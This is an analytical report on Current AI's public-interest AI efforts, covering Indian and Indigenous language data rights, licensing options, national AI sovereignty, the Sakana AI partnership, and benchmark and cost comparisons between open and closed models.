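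The February session ended with the announcement of a competition to develop the device further, for which Bhashini promised $110,000. When the VYOMA Innovation Challenge opened in June, the prizes totalled up to 8 million rupees, which Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* (2026) converts to about $83,000. The organisers haven't explained the difference, but the earlier figure may have included other costs, such as the free developer kits for twenty shortlisted teams.

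The competition also became less international. FinTech BizNews' *Multilingual Open-Source AI Prototype Presented* (2026) reported plans for a "Global Innovation Challenge" for engineering students and people early in their careers. According to fundsforNGOs (2026), the final terms admitted companies and start-ups registered in India and required any other team to register if selected.

In those terms, the organisers describe the prototype as "intentionally incomplete" and ask entrants to make it smaller, cheaper and less demanding of power. This is fair for a six-week prototype, and it suggests that the organisers considered its size, cost and power use to be problems. Winners could also get a chance to deploy their work with government departments, according to The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA innovation* (2026).

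Bhashini's *VYOMA Innovation Challenge* (2026), published before the final in New Delhi on 15 September, reports that the organisers received 135 applications and chose ten finalists, all with working prototypes. The entries included offline tools for diagnosing crop diseases, a livestock health check, a device that reads documents aloud to people who can't read, and an assistant for village health workers. The fact that ten teams adapted the device in a few months is better evidence that it works as a platform than anything on stage in February, though it is weaker evidence that the products work well, because the jurors were the heads of Bhashini and Kalpa Impact, which ran the competition, and an official from Bhashini's ministry. The jury was due to pick four winners, but their names don't seem to have been widely reported.

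The organisers' announcements give no price for Suno Sutra, no number of users and no results from field trials. The price will matter a lot because many of the intended users already own a phone. Sarvam is working with device manufacturers on local models, and a farmer whose next phone has one won't need a second device. Suno Sutra could still be better for some users, such as a blind person who wants a button that is easy to find by touch, or a clinic that shares one device among its patients.

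## Who controls the data and the technology: communities and states

Suno Sutra keeps its owner's questions on the device, but its speech and translation models were trained on other people's voices and texts, and its processor comes from an American company. People who work on AI policy use the word "sovereignty" for both the data issue and the supplier issue, although the problems are different. Community data control is the right of a group, such as the speakers of a language, to decide whether and how others use its language and cultural data. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run, or replace, without depending on one foreign supplier.

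A state can gain more control over AI technology without communities gaining more control over their data. If Indian chips replaced Nvidia's in the device, India would depend less on foreign companies, but speakers of Bhili, the tribal language that Bhashini recently digitised, would have no more say than before over how their language is used.

### Bibles as training data

As an example of a community losing control, Bdeir cites missionary Bible translations, which The Next Web reported were used as training data for some Indigenous languages without the speakers' agreement.

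Developers have practical reasons to use these texts. In many small languages, the New Testament is the longest published text. Its chapter and verse numbers are also much the same in every language, so software can match each verse with its English version without a translator. In 2023, Meta trained speech models for more than 1,100 languages largely on recorded readings of the New Testament.

This can all be legal, because copyright in a translation normally belongs to the translators or the organisation that employed them, which may be a mission society on another continent. A developer who gets the society's permission has satisfied copyright law, which doesn't give anybody rights over a language itself. The model may still handle the speakers' words for things common in the Bible, such as "shepherd", better than their words for modern things, such as "password".

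A Bible project can also involve the speakers from the start. Avodah, which uses AI to help translate the Bible, selects 1,200 verses with members of a community, according to the National Association of Evangelicals. The members also contribute texts such as poetry, legal documents and children's stories. Within five months the software can draft the whole Bible with about 70% accuracy, and the community's corrections improve later drafts. But people who volunteer for a Bible translation are likely to be Christians, and some of their neighbours might have refused to contribute.

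### The CARE principles

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published four principles for data about Indigenous peoples, known as CARE:

- Collective benefit: the community as a whole should gain from the use of its data.
- Authority to control: the community decides who may use the data and how.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must show how their work supports the community, for example by training its members.
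- Ethics: the community's own view of harm and benefit counts at every stage, including future uses that nobody planned at the start.

By these standards, a developer who wanted to train a model on a Bible translated by missionaries would have to ask permission from the language's speakers as well as the mission society, and give the speakers something in return, such as a good keyboard for their language.

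The Alliance was responding to the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR aims to make data easy to use but doesn't address whether the people the data describes wanted anyone to use it. An archive can follow both sets of principles, for example by listing a collection of songs in a public catalogue while letting the singers' community approve each request to hear them.

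Martin Tisné, who chairs Current AI's board, raised the most demanding version of the idea at the New Delhi session where engineers presented Suno Sutra. As he understands Māori culture, any information about it is part of the culture, so the community has a claim even to data that outsiders collected. According to Digital Watch's transcript, the officials on his panel were more cautious. Abhishek Singh agreed that communities must be involved, but thought the rules should depend on the subject, with combined farming data shared widely and health data handled more carefully.

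Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, saw a tension between the interests of a culture and those of its artists. A culture benefits when AI represents it, but individual artists may want payment or the right to refuse. She suggested letting living artists opt out and using historical material more freely. That may suit French cinema but could work badly for Indigenous knowledge, since a community may guard its oldest ceremonies more closely than its recent songs.

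CARE also doesn't settle who speaks for a community. In parts of the Amazon, the Federation of Indigenous Organizations of the Rio Negro does. IBM Research and the University of São Paulo followed its protocols before trying out writing tools for the Nheengatu language in two communities' schools, according to Yẽgatu Digital, the resulting project. IBM Research's *Can AI help to promote endangered Indigenous languages?* says the team feeds translated texts back into its model only with the community's permission. Hausa, by contrast, has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no organisation could consent for all of them.

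### What the first four grants are for

Current AI's first grants went to four organisations that approach these questions differently. The Next Web reported only the total, $3.2 million, and the individual sums don't seem to be public. No results seem to be public either, which is unsurprising about six months after the awards. Bdeir admits that no grantee has fully solved the question of who owns the data.

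#### Masakhane's African language datasets

The Masakhane African Languages Hub, based in Kenya, grew out of a network of researchers, linguists and other volunteers across the continent. Current AI is helping to pay for the Hub's datasets in more than 50 African languages. The grant probably adds to a programme for 50 languages that the Hub opened in January 2026 with money from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development funders. According to iAfrica, that programme covers recordings for speech recognition in 18 languages, datasets combining different media in 40, and studies of how well AI performs in real use.

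The Hub passes money on to local teams. The best guide to what such teams do is LINGUA Africa, a separate programme run with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Brittle Paper (2026) reported in August that the programme had chosen 26 of more than 800 applications. Arusha Technical College is building Tanzania's first substantial dataset of the country's sign language. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, wants models to recognise differences between four Hausa dialects instead of treating them all as the standard form.

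These projects put African researchers in charge of work that foreign companies might otherwise do, and CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* calls Masakhane one of the strongest examples of its kind. But a network of researchers is not the same as the speakers of a language. A farmer who records 200 sentences for a university team has different interests from the team, which needs publications and future grants.

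#### The Institute for Worldmaking's archives

The grant in Lebanon funds work on Arab cultural archives. The Institute for Worldmaking runs FAHRAS, a searchable database of how major institutions acquire, describe or leave out futurist works by Arab artists, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)*.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so if a museum labels a nineteenth-century European fantasy of a harem as a scene of Arab life, a model may learn to draw Arab life that way. Bdeir told Graham's interviewer that much imagery of the Arab world is colonial. When she arrived at Current AI, it created a grant programme called Culture Preservation in response.

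A single rule for all cultural data would fail some communities. The Institute complains that mainstream AI datasets exclude much of the Arab world, while in Bdeir's Bible example, developers included Indigenous communities without asking them.

#### Portal sem Porteiras in the Amazon

Portal sem Porteiras, a Brazilian association with a background in community-run internet networks, is working on offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the territory. Typically, in such a system, a small computer in the village stores recordings and maps, and people's phones connect to it over a local wireless network. Current AI hasn't explained in any detail how this one will work.

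Members of the Mura, Sateré-Mawé and Tikuna peoples use the messaging service Telegram to send voice recordings, pictures and videos to a chatbot called Tainá, which uses them as training data, according to Atmos' *Indigenous Groups Are Safeguarding Culture With Their Own ChatGPT*. Telegram is convenient for anyone with a phone signal, but the recordings pass through a foreign company's computers, so the communities' control over them depends partly on that company.

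#### The African Internet Rights Alliance's audits

The fourth grantee, a network of digital rights groups, is receiving money from Current AI for tools that check AI systems. An auditor could, for example, send a loan company's AI 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whether applications with names from one ethnic group are refused more often. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. Audits give people some influence over systems that others have built, though an audit can't force the loan company to fix anything.

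The Ford Foundation, one of Current AI's core partners, had already approved $350,000 in April 2025 to support cooperation among the Alliance's members and allies, according to the foundation's *Article 19 Eastern Africa*.

### A dataset that anyone can copy

The hardest problem for community control is open licensing. LINGUA Africa gives data projects up to $50,000 in cash, which might pay for recording several hundred people speaking a language that no voice assistant understands. According to ICTworks, all LINGUA Africa projects must contribute openly licensed resources. Typical open licences let anyone copy the recordings for any purpose, including sale, and can't be revoked. Google or Microsoft could therefore add the recordings to its training data without paying or telling the speakers.

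Speakers of a small language might be glad if a company copied their dataset. They use WhatsApp and Android too, and the company may give them a working voice keyboard years sooner than a nonprofit could. Bdeir told the New Delhi audience that she, her mother and her sisters message each other in English, partly because voice recognition in Arabic was never good enough. Her family would have been better off if the companies behind their phones had had more Arabic to train on.

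But by then the community has lost its main leverage to demand payment, free access to the finished product, or a promise not to sell the technology to the police. A local start-up hoping to offer the first good speech service in the language would also have to compete with a company that got the same recordings for free.

Some of Current AI's aims conflict. The MacArthur Foundation and its partners founded it partly to widen access to datasets, but Bdeir now talks about consent and keeping data local. She also argues that people must be able to inspect AI, which requires open training data. If a model is trained on recordings that a community keeps private, outsiders can't trace the model's mistakes back to them. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows private data, so Current AI could still call such a model open source, though it wouldn't be fully open in the way Apertus is.

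### Three ways to keep control

Communities that want to avoid this outcome mainly have three options.

| Terms | Can a large company train on the data? | Can a local student use it? | What if the community changes its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Yes | Yes | Existing copies remain legal |
| Restricted licence | Only on the community's terms, if it obeys them | Usually | It can refuse new users |
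| Storage in the territory | No, unless a copy gets out | With the community's help | It can delete the data |
| Consent that can be withdrawn | Until the withdrawal | Until the withdrawal | New versions leave the data out, but existing models don't change |

#### Restricted licences

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. The licence treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the data and favours uses that benefit Māori. Researchers at the University of Pretoria drafted the Nwulite Obodo licence for African datasets. It gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere.

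Communities that share data can leave the paperwork to a platform. Mozilla Data Collective, a British social enterprise, lets them set the terms for datasets they share through it. Its founders thought that a nonprofit would struggle to build infrastructure at scale and that venture investors would push a start-up toward profit (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

All these licences are hard to enforce. A speech model doesn't show which recordings it was trained on, so a community might never find out that a company broke the rules, and few villages could afford to sue. In some countries the company may not need a licence. Japan's copyright law, for example, lets developers train on protected works without permission in most cases.

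A licence for one collection also doesn't cover other material in the same language. Te Hiku Media's conditions on its own recordings didn't stop OpenAI from training its speech model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio, by OpenAI's figures. A licence that excludes some users also isn't open source, so a strict reading of AI Potluck's promise would exclude datasets released under one.

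#### Storage in the territory

Local storage solves the enforcement problem, because a company can't train on recordings it never receives. It suits material whose spread could do lasting damage, such as maps of sacred places or valuable timber.

However, a flood or a stolen computer could destroy the only copy, and a backup somewhere else weakens the protection. Small computers can run a modest model but not train a good one from scratch. Developers can instead train a model on several local computers and send only the changes in its weights to a central computer, but researchers have sometimes reconstructed training examples from such changes. If the community publishes the finished model, the model may also reveal some of what the recordings contain.

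#### Consent that can be withdrawn

An elder who agreed to be recorded might later regret it. Some communities also don't want others to hear a person's voice after they die. Deleting the recordings from a dataset takes seconds, but removing their influence from a trained model is much harder because training spreads it over billions of weights. The only sure way is to retrain the model without them, which for a model like Apertus would cost tens of millions of dollars in computing. Researchers are developing cheaper ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is difficult to prove that none of its influence remains.

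Bouverot recommended leaving decisions about who may use people's data to trusted third parties, who could let researchers use patients' data but refuse insurers. People would then not have to read every request themselves. According to Tisné, though, few if any of these arrangements have reached the scale needed to make a difference.

For most communities, a mixture makes more sense than any single remedy. They could publish a dictionary under an open licence, license recordings of everyday speech to users who accept conditions, and keep recordings of ceremonies in the village. They would have to decide before the first release, because they have full control only until then.

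### Choice or self-sufficiency

States have a stronger position than villages because they can pass laws, build data centres and buy thousands of chips, but nearly all of them still depend on foreign technology. According to the research centre CSET, governments that pursue technological sovereignty want control over sensitive data, secure critical infrastructure and less reliance on foreign technology.

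Taken to its limit, that means self-sufficiency. In New Delhi, Singh described the ideal as a country controlling all five layers of AI: energy, data centres, chips, models and applications. He expects India to design its own chips within three to five years and to have a factory for them in five to ten. Until then, he would settle for India deciding which chips to buy and how to use them without suppliers attaching conditions, which he would also count as sovereignty. Bouverot also defined sovereignty as "having a choice", and pointed out that even the United States can't do everything alone.

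She is right about chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it depends on more than 5,000 suppliers, including the German lens maker Zeiss, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty*. This is also a problem for Singh's more modest definition, because a country can't choose between suppliers when there is only one.

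Having several suppliers may also give a ministry less protection than it seems to. If a ministry splits its chatbot between two American cloud companies, one decision in Washington could still stop both. European companies experienced this kind of cutoff in 2026, when they lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A cloud service can stop overnight, but chips in the ministry's own building should keep working for years after an export ban. With those chips and a downloaded model, the ministry would have time to find another supplier.

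Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) proposes "managed interdependence" as the practical alternative to self-sufficiency. Under this approach, which a small country could start next year, governments would list what they depend on at each layer, fix what they can, buy from more suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching easier.

How much of the stack a country needs also depends on what it wants AI to do. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* separates uses for which "good enough" AI will do from uses that need the most advanced models. A tax office could probably answer routine questions with an older open model, but defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models would probably require a more advanced one.

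### Tisné's case for a shared stack

Tisné made the fullest argument for Current AI's approach in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), which Groupe d'études géopolitiques published just before the New Delhi summit. He has an interest in the argument because he founded Current AI, which the article presents as part of the solution.

Tisné argues that only the United States and China can aspire to a complete national AI stack, and that other countries shouldn't want one because it costs too much. He says they need AI that fits their own history, culture and public services. Most of the parts can be the same everywhere, so France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco could develop open components together and adapt them at home. He compares this to the Non-Aligned Movement, in which countries tried to stay neutral during the Cold War.

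Each state would sort its AI stack into three groups: parts it must control itself, parts it can get from foreign suppliers, and parts that should be open to everyone. Sovereignty would then mean resilience, with countries pooling what they can and keeping for themselves only what they can realistically own. He thinks models of similar ability are becoming interchangeable, so the value lies in good local data and useful applications. He also thinks governments focus too much on data centres. The computing power that a given sum buys has doubled about every two years for a decade, while ways of sharing data that people trust have hardly advanced.

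The argument works well for software. If ten countries use the same open translation model, none has to pay for it alone, and no supplier can withdraw it. Tisné's claim that a more open stack is more resilient is less convincing. An open model still needs chips and electricity. A component that depends on one volunteer is also fragile, even if everybody can read its code, and Tisné himself notes that volunteers maintain many critical pieces of open-source software almost unaided.

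A shared stack is also hard to fund, because each government benefits from an open component whether or not it contributed. Tisné writes that international platforms such as Current AI already exist but need far more money and talent. These platforms also compete for both. One of them, the AI Alliance, runs Project Tapestry, a consortium that shares computing power to build "culturally-aligned models". Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) supports a stack alongside those of America and China, but calls it "a formidable undertaking".

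"Non-aligned" is also a generous description of Current AI. France belongs to NATO, and two of Current AI's seven core partners are American technology companies. The label fits the product better, because anyone could use it without joining a side. That increasingly appeals to governments. Bdeir told Graham's interviewer that safety alone doesn't sell openness, and that its main selling points are now resilience and sovereignty.

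### The agreement with Sakana AI

Current AI's agreement with Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is its first chance to test this with a partner from a rich country outside the West. The two plan shared open components for Japanese and for communities in the Global South. No agreement text, budget or joint product seems to be public, so the test has to rely on Sakana AI's existing work.

Sakana AI (2026) explained in December that it made Namazu, its model for Japanese users, by further training open-weight models on Japanese language, culture and business. The announcement didn't name the original models, but Namazu is reportedly built on a Chinese one.

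Sakana AI's Japanese model is built on a Chinese one, so it isn't self-sufficient by any measure, but the company still has some choice. It has its own copy of the weights, which the Chinese developer can't withdraw, and it could repeat the Japanese training on another model if it had to. This is close to what Tisné recommends, since the company shares the expensive base model and does the local training itself.

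The drawbacks are that Sakana AI probably can't inspect the original training data and can't decide whether the Chinese developer keeps releasing new weights. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Further training can correct known problems of this kind but not ones that nobody has noticed. If the developer stopped releasing new weights, Namazu would keep working, but the model it is built on would slowly go out of date.

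Sakana AI reduces its dependence on any one supplier with another product, Fugu Max, which divides a task among models from a large pool. The company says it is also bringing Nvidia's open models into the Fugu system. Customers can switch from OpenAI's models to Fugu Max or Namazu by changing one address in their software, and could leave just as easily, which is the kind of portability Brookings recommends. But Fugu Max still relies on foreign models, and customers reach both products through Sakana AI's own service, so they don't get the independence that comes with having the weights.

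The Global South half of the plan has shown little sign of progress so far. Sakana AI's free app came out on 2 December in Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. The company's new programme for start-ups excludes companies operating in the EU, Britain or Switzerland because of European data protection rules, although France is a major funder of Current AI. Neither the app nor the programme is part of the agreement, but they show which markets the company is pursuing in its own business.

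In late November the company also set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, and made defence and intelligence one of its core businesses. Ren Ito, who was one of Current AI's champions at its launch, runs the subsidiary. Sakana AI argues that Japan needs to develop, own and operate more critical defence technologies at home, and that this strengthens the country's "AI sovereignty". Tisné's scheme allows for that, since defence is an obvious candidate for the parts a state must control itself. But the same company is working on a stack for everyone and another for the Japanese military. People who contribute recordings to the public stack might want to know that an ordinary open licence also allows their use in the military one.

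### When a state and a community want different things

Governments and small communities both fear depending on a few foreign companies, and an open model that runs on local computers helps both. Communities also need the state, because only a law or a court can force a company to respect the communities' conditions.

The interests of communities and states diverge once the technology works. A speech recogniser for a minority language lets a nurse dictate notes in that language, but it also lets the police search thousands of recorded phone calls. A government may consider the recordings used to build it a national resource for the country's start-ups, while the speakers may trust their own government no more than Silicon Valley. An Indigenous people in a land dispute with the state can protect its data from both the government and technology companies by keeping it inside its territory.

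National policies can also protect the main language and neglect the others. In New Delhi, Tisné recalled the French law that requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. Songs in France's regional languages count towards the same quota, so a station can meet it without playing anything in Breton. AI built to represent "French culture" could similarly leave out regional cultures. Bouverot seemed aware of this, and said she wanted regional communities to find their own culture in the AI.

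Languages can also cross national borders. Nheengatu has speakers in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela, so three national AI programmes could collect data in it under three sets of rules. A community that refused permission in one country might find its language in another country's dataset.

Current AI has made promises to both governments and communities, but governments have more power over it because they help to fund it, while communities receive its grants. If a partner government wanted an open national dataset and the speakers of a language wanted their data left out, Current AI would risk losing money by supporting the speakers. It could commit in advance to letting each grantee choose the licence for its data and to giving the communities concerned a veto over release. It does not appear to have published such a rule, or the licence terms of its first four grants.

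## Whether it can be an alternative to Big Tech's AI

Governments and communities have different reasons for supporting Current AI, but it promises both of them an alternative to Big Tech. In the podcast interview that Graham published, Bdeir described the mission as creating "an alternative AI system that is open and for the public interest". "Alternative" can mean at least four things here:

- A substitute does the same work as well as the companies' products. A programmer could cancel her ChatGPT subscription and not miss it.
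- A fallback keeps essential work going if a supplier withdraws. A hospital might need it only in the month after an export ban.
- A service for neglected people does something that no company does well, such as answering health questions in a language with 20,000 speakers.
- A rival changes how companies behave, even towards customers who never use it.

Current AI could succeed in one of these roles and fail in the others, so each needs its own evidence. Scores on shared tests can show whether a model is a substitute. The best test of a fallback is to switch off the main supplier for a day and see what stops working. The case for serving neglected people depends on how badly the companies' products handle their languages, and whether that is improving without public money. To show that it is a rival, Current AI would need evidence that a company changed course because of it.

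### How far behind the open models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests into a single score. Office work, programming, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. In many of the tests the model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself.

In November 2026, Anthropic's best model led with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models.

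| Model | Developer | How open it is | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Open-weight | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight | 33 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | Open-weight | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open-weight | 26 |
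| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | Open-weight | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | MBZUAI (United Arab Emirates) | Fully open, if its developers release the data | 18 |
| Apertus 70B, OLMo 3 | Swiss public institutions; Allen Institute for AI | Fully open | None |

Fully open models are a long way behind Big Tech's. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history, but the biggest version was not yet fully open. According to Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the developers had released its final weights but had only promised the data and training code. The biggest version also scored slightly lower than Qwen3.8, a Chinese model with about a fourteenth as many weights.

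Apertus, the model behind Alpha Chat, shares the top score for openness in a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, but has no score on the current test of ability. The closest substitute is an estimate from Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus in its products. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, he says the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5 is better than the first, but the American models have also improved since then.

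How quickly open-weight models are catching up or falling behind depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models on average. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October and reported that the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A few weeks later, the release of Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap to 19 points.

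One likely reason is that 60% of the new score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. The new tests also include more of the long research and programming tasks where closed models are strongest. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that this will continue, because companies are now training models for fields such as law and healthcare, where the material isn't on the public web for others to copy.

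The scores probably exaggerate the difference that someone with a free account would notice. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 58 with no limit on how long it worked on each task, at a cost of about $10 a task. At its lowest setting, it cost about $1 a task and scored 35, which is worse than Kimi. A company that gives a chatbot away has good reason to choose the cheaper setting, but so would a public operator.

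Not everyone needs the best model. The Swiss canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus to other models for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, though this rests on its own internal tests. Apertus already seems to be a real substitute for Big Tech's models in translation. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried it for answering citizens' questions, found version 1.5 more useful than the first version but hasn't yet used it for a client. Liip's main complaint was that too many answers went beyond what the sources supported.

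Current AI has built its alternative on Apertus, a model that its Swiss developers don't present as a general substitute for Big Tech's AI. Imanol Schlag, one of the team's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the model is "not about competing with frontier models", meaning the most capable ones.

### What it would take to catch up

Money is the obvious obstacle. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about 200 times the $400 million that Current AI's funders have promised. Neither organization will spend all of its money on training models.

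The computing for Apertus would have cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices, so $400 million could pay for four to eleven models like it, but not for one frontier model. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the leading companies' models have "many trillions" of parameters, compared with 70 billion for Apertus, and think those models use several times as much data.

It would be cheaper for Current AI to wait for someone else to release a better model. Prices for a given level of ability are falling fast. GPT-6.2 Sol does about as well as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI flagship, at about 15% of the cost per task. If Alpha Chat's partners replaced Apertus with Kimi, they would get a far more capable chatbot without training a model. But they would depend on a Chinese company's secret training data, and Bdeir could no longer trace a picture of orange hummus back to its source.

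AI Singapore, a government programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the earliest versions from scratch on openly licensed text, then switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba because they were more capable for the money. It has now also made a version from Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it did so because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. Teo also accepts that full openness rules out some data and that this reduces performance.

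The Chinese lead in open-weight models makes the choice more awkward for Current AI's Western funders. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers the adoption of about 1,500 open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every open model people were discussing came from China. Thinking Machines' score of 31 suggests that an American company's model can again come close to most Chinese ones, though not to Kimi.

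### The bill for a free service

Suppose ten million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. That is around 3,700 English words, enough for a few short exchanges. The yearly cost is

users × tokens per person per day × 365 × price per token

Ten million people would use 18.25 trillion tokens a year, which would cost about $9 million at $0.50 per million tokens. Serving a billion people would cost about $900 million a year.

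The price makes a great difference. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Artificial Analysis combines such prices by assuming that a model reads three tokens for every one it writes, which gives

(3 × $2 + 1 × $10) ÷ 4 = $4 per million tokens

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16 by the same method. The $0.50 in the example is an assumed price for a cheap model, in the middle of Artificial Analysis's three price bands.

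| Price per million tokens | 10 million people | 1 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (a cheap model) | $9 million | $913 million |
| $4 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | $73 million | $7.3 billion |
| $16 (Claude Fable 5.2) | $292 million | $29.2 billion |

Spread over five years, Current AI's $400 million comes to $80 million a year. With that, it could afford a modest chatbot for ten million people and keep most of its budget for grants, but it couldn't afford one for a billion people at any of these prices. The figures leave out staff, safety tools and customer support, and they would double for a language that needs twice as many tokens per sentence as English.

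An agent that compares flights or fixes a computer program may use a hundred times as many tokens as a conversation. This would seem to multiply the cost by a hundred, so that serving ten million people would cost as much as serving a billion does in the table.

In practice the increase is smaller, because an agent mostly rereads the same material. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.2, the model wrote only about one token for every hundred it read. Software can save its calculations for text that the model has already processed, a technique called caching, and OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million such tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $8 for new ones. Suppose 90% of an agent's tokens are repeats at a twentieth of the normal reading price, 9% are new text and 1% are written by the model at five times the reading price. If p is the reading price, the average token costs

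0.90 × p/20 + 0.09 × p + 0.01 × 5p = 0.185p

An average chat token costs 2p under the three-to-one rule, so a hundred times as many tokens would cost about nine times as much. The bill for ten million people with the cheap model would rise from $9 million to about $84 million, which would use up the whole $80 million a year. The 90% is a favourable assumption, since an agent that keeps opening new documents would cost more.

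Current AI can't afford to offer the public strong models for hard tasks. In October the cheapest of the ten leading models cost $0.96 for each of Artificial Analysis's test tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 now costs $26.54. If ten million people each gave an agent one such task a month, the yearly cost would be $115 million with the cheaper model and $3.2 billion with Claude Fable 5.2. Most people's tasks are simpler than these tests, but a public service with this budget would still have to ration agents, charge for them or offer only weak ones.

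### If a supplier withdraws

A fallback can be much worse than the product it replaces and still be valuable. European companies that lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 would presumably have preferred a model half as capable to none. Governments are most interested in having a fallback, according to Bdeir, who promotes openness to them mainly as a source of resilience.

Any open-weight model offers some of this protection, because nobody can take back a copy. At least 19 providers already offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a customer who loses one could move to another. Kimi's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so running a copy means renting space in a data centre. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, needs about 14 gigabytes and would fit on a good laptop. An office that only wanted to keep its chatbot running could download a Chinese model today and would not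 need Current AI.

Current AI could add a model whose training data people can examine, which matters to a ministry worried about hidden political slants. It could also help with everything around the model, though Alpha Chat doesn't offer much of this so far. TIC's en la Web's *Current AI quiere ser la web pública de la IA* (2026), a critical article for Spanish web developers, lists what a business would need to rely on the chatbot: guaranteed service levels, technical support, predictable bills, documents showing that it complies with European privacy law, and someone to call when it makes up deadlines for returning goods. A fallback without these might be enough for a ministry that has its own engineers, but not for a small online shop.

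AI Singapore's history is encouraging. It has built versions of SEA-LION on models from Google, Alibaba and the Swiss team, so a public body can change its underlying model and continue its work. Alpha Chat's partners could test this by running the service on a different model for a week and publishing a list of what broke. A sudden withdrawal of Big Tech's AI would be a harder test, because the public service would need enough computers to handle all the new users at once.

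### Are small languages still neglected?

According to The Next Web, Bdeir argues that the dominance of English leaves most of the world's cultures out of AI entirely. "Entirely" is too strong, but studies of African languages support her general point.

IrokoBench (2025), by David Adelani and colleagues, tested language models on logic, mathematics and general knowledge, using questions that people had translated into 17 African languages. The models did much worse in these languages than in English or French, and open models did much worse than closed ones. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, reached only 63% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that time, a charity that replaced ChatGPT with an open model would probably have given Hausa speakers worse service. Translating the questions into English first helped some of the larger open models, which is some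 support for the way Suno Sutra works.

Those models date from 2024, and the companies' models have improved since then. OpenAI had professional translators translate a multiple-choice exam into 14 languages. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language, GPT-4o got about 62% of the questions right, and GPT-5 got about 81% in August 2025, compared with 91% in Spanish. This improvement happened without a public option. But Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, so smaller languages may not have gained as much, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can write good Yoruba or understand a farmer who speaks it with a strong accent.

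Speech recognition has improved even for much smaller languages. In November 2025 Meta released free speech recognition software for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such software had covered before. By Meta's own figures, the software gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of all the languages it covers. Meta had help from nonprofit projects, including Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects recordings from volunteers. Funding public datasets can therefore improve commercial products too.

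Neglect is real but shrinking, at least for larger languages and for speech. This weakens the case for a public service that only offers ordinary chatbots in more languages, since companies may offer them first. The case is stronger for languages too small to attract much commercial effort, and for communities that want a say in how others use their recordings, which better test scores don't give them.

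Such a service would also be cheap to run. If all 20,000 speakers of a small language used 5,000 tokens a day at $0.50 per million, the computing would cost about $18,000 a year. Even with twice as many tokens per sentence, it would cost less than one engineer's salary. The main expenses are recording speakers, checking translations and correcting the model's mistakes, and a grant of $800,000 could pay for much of that work.

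One advantage of Apertus for this work is that 40% of its training data is non-English, compared with roughly 10% for typical models, by an estimate that Swissinfo quotes. That helps explain its success with translation in Ticino, but it doesn't show that the model works well in most of its 1,800 or so languages. Current AI hasn't published any tests of Alpha Chat in Romansh, Hausa or any other language.

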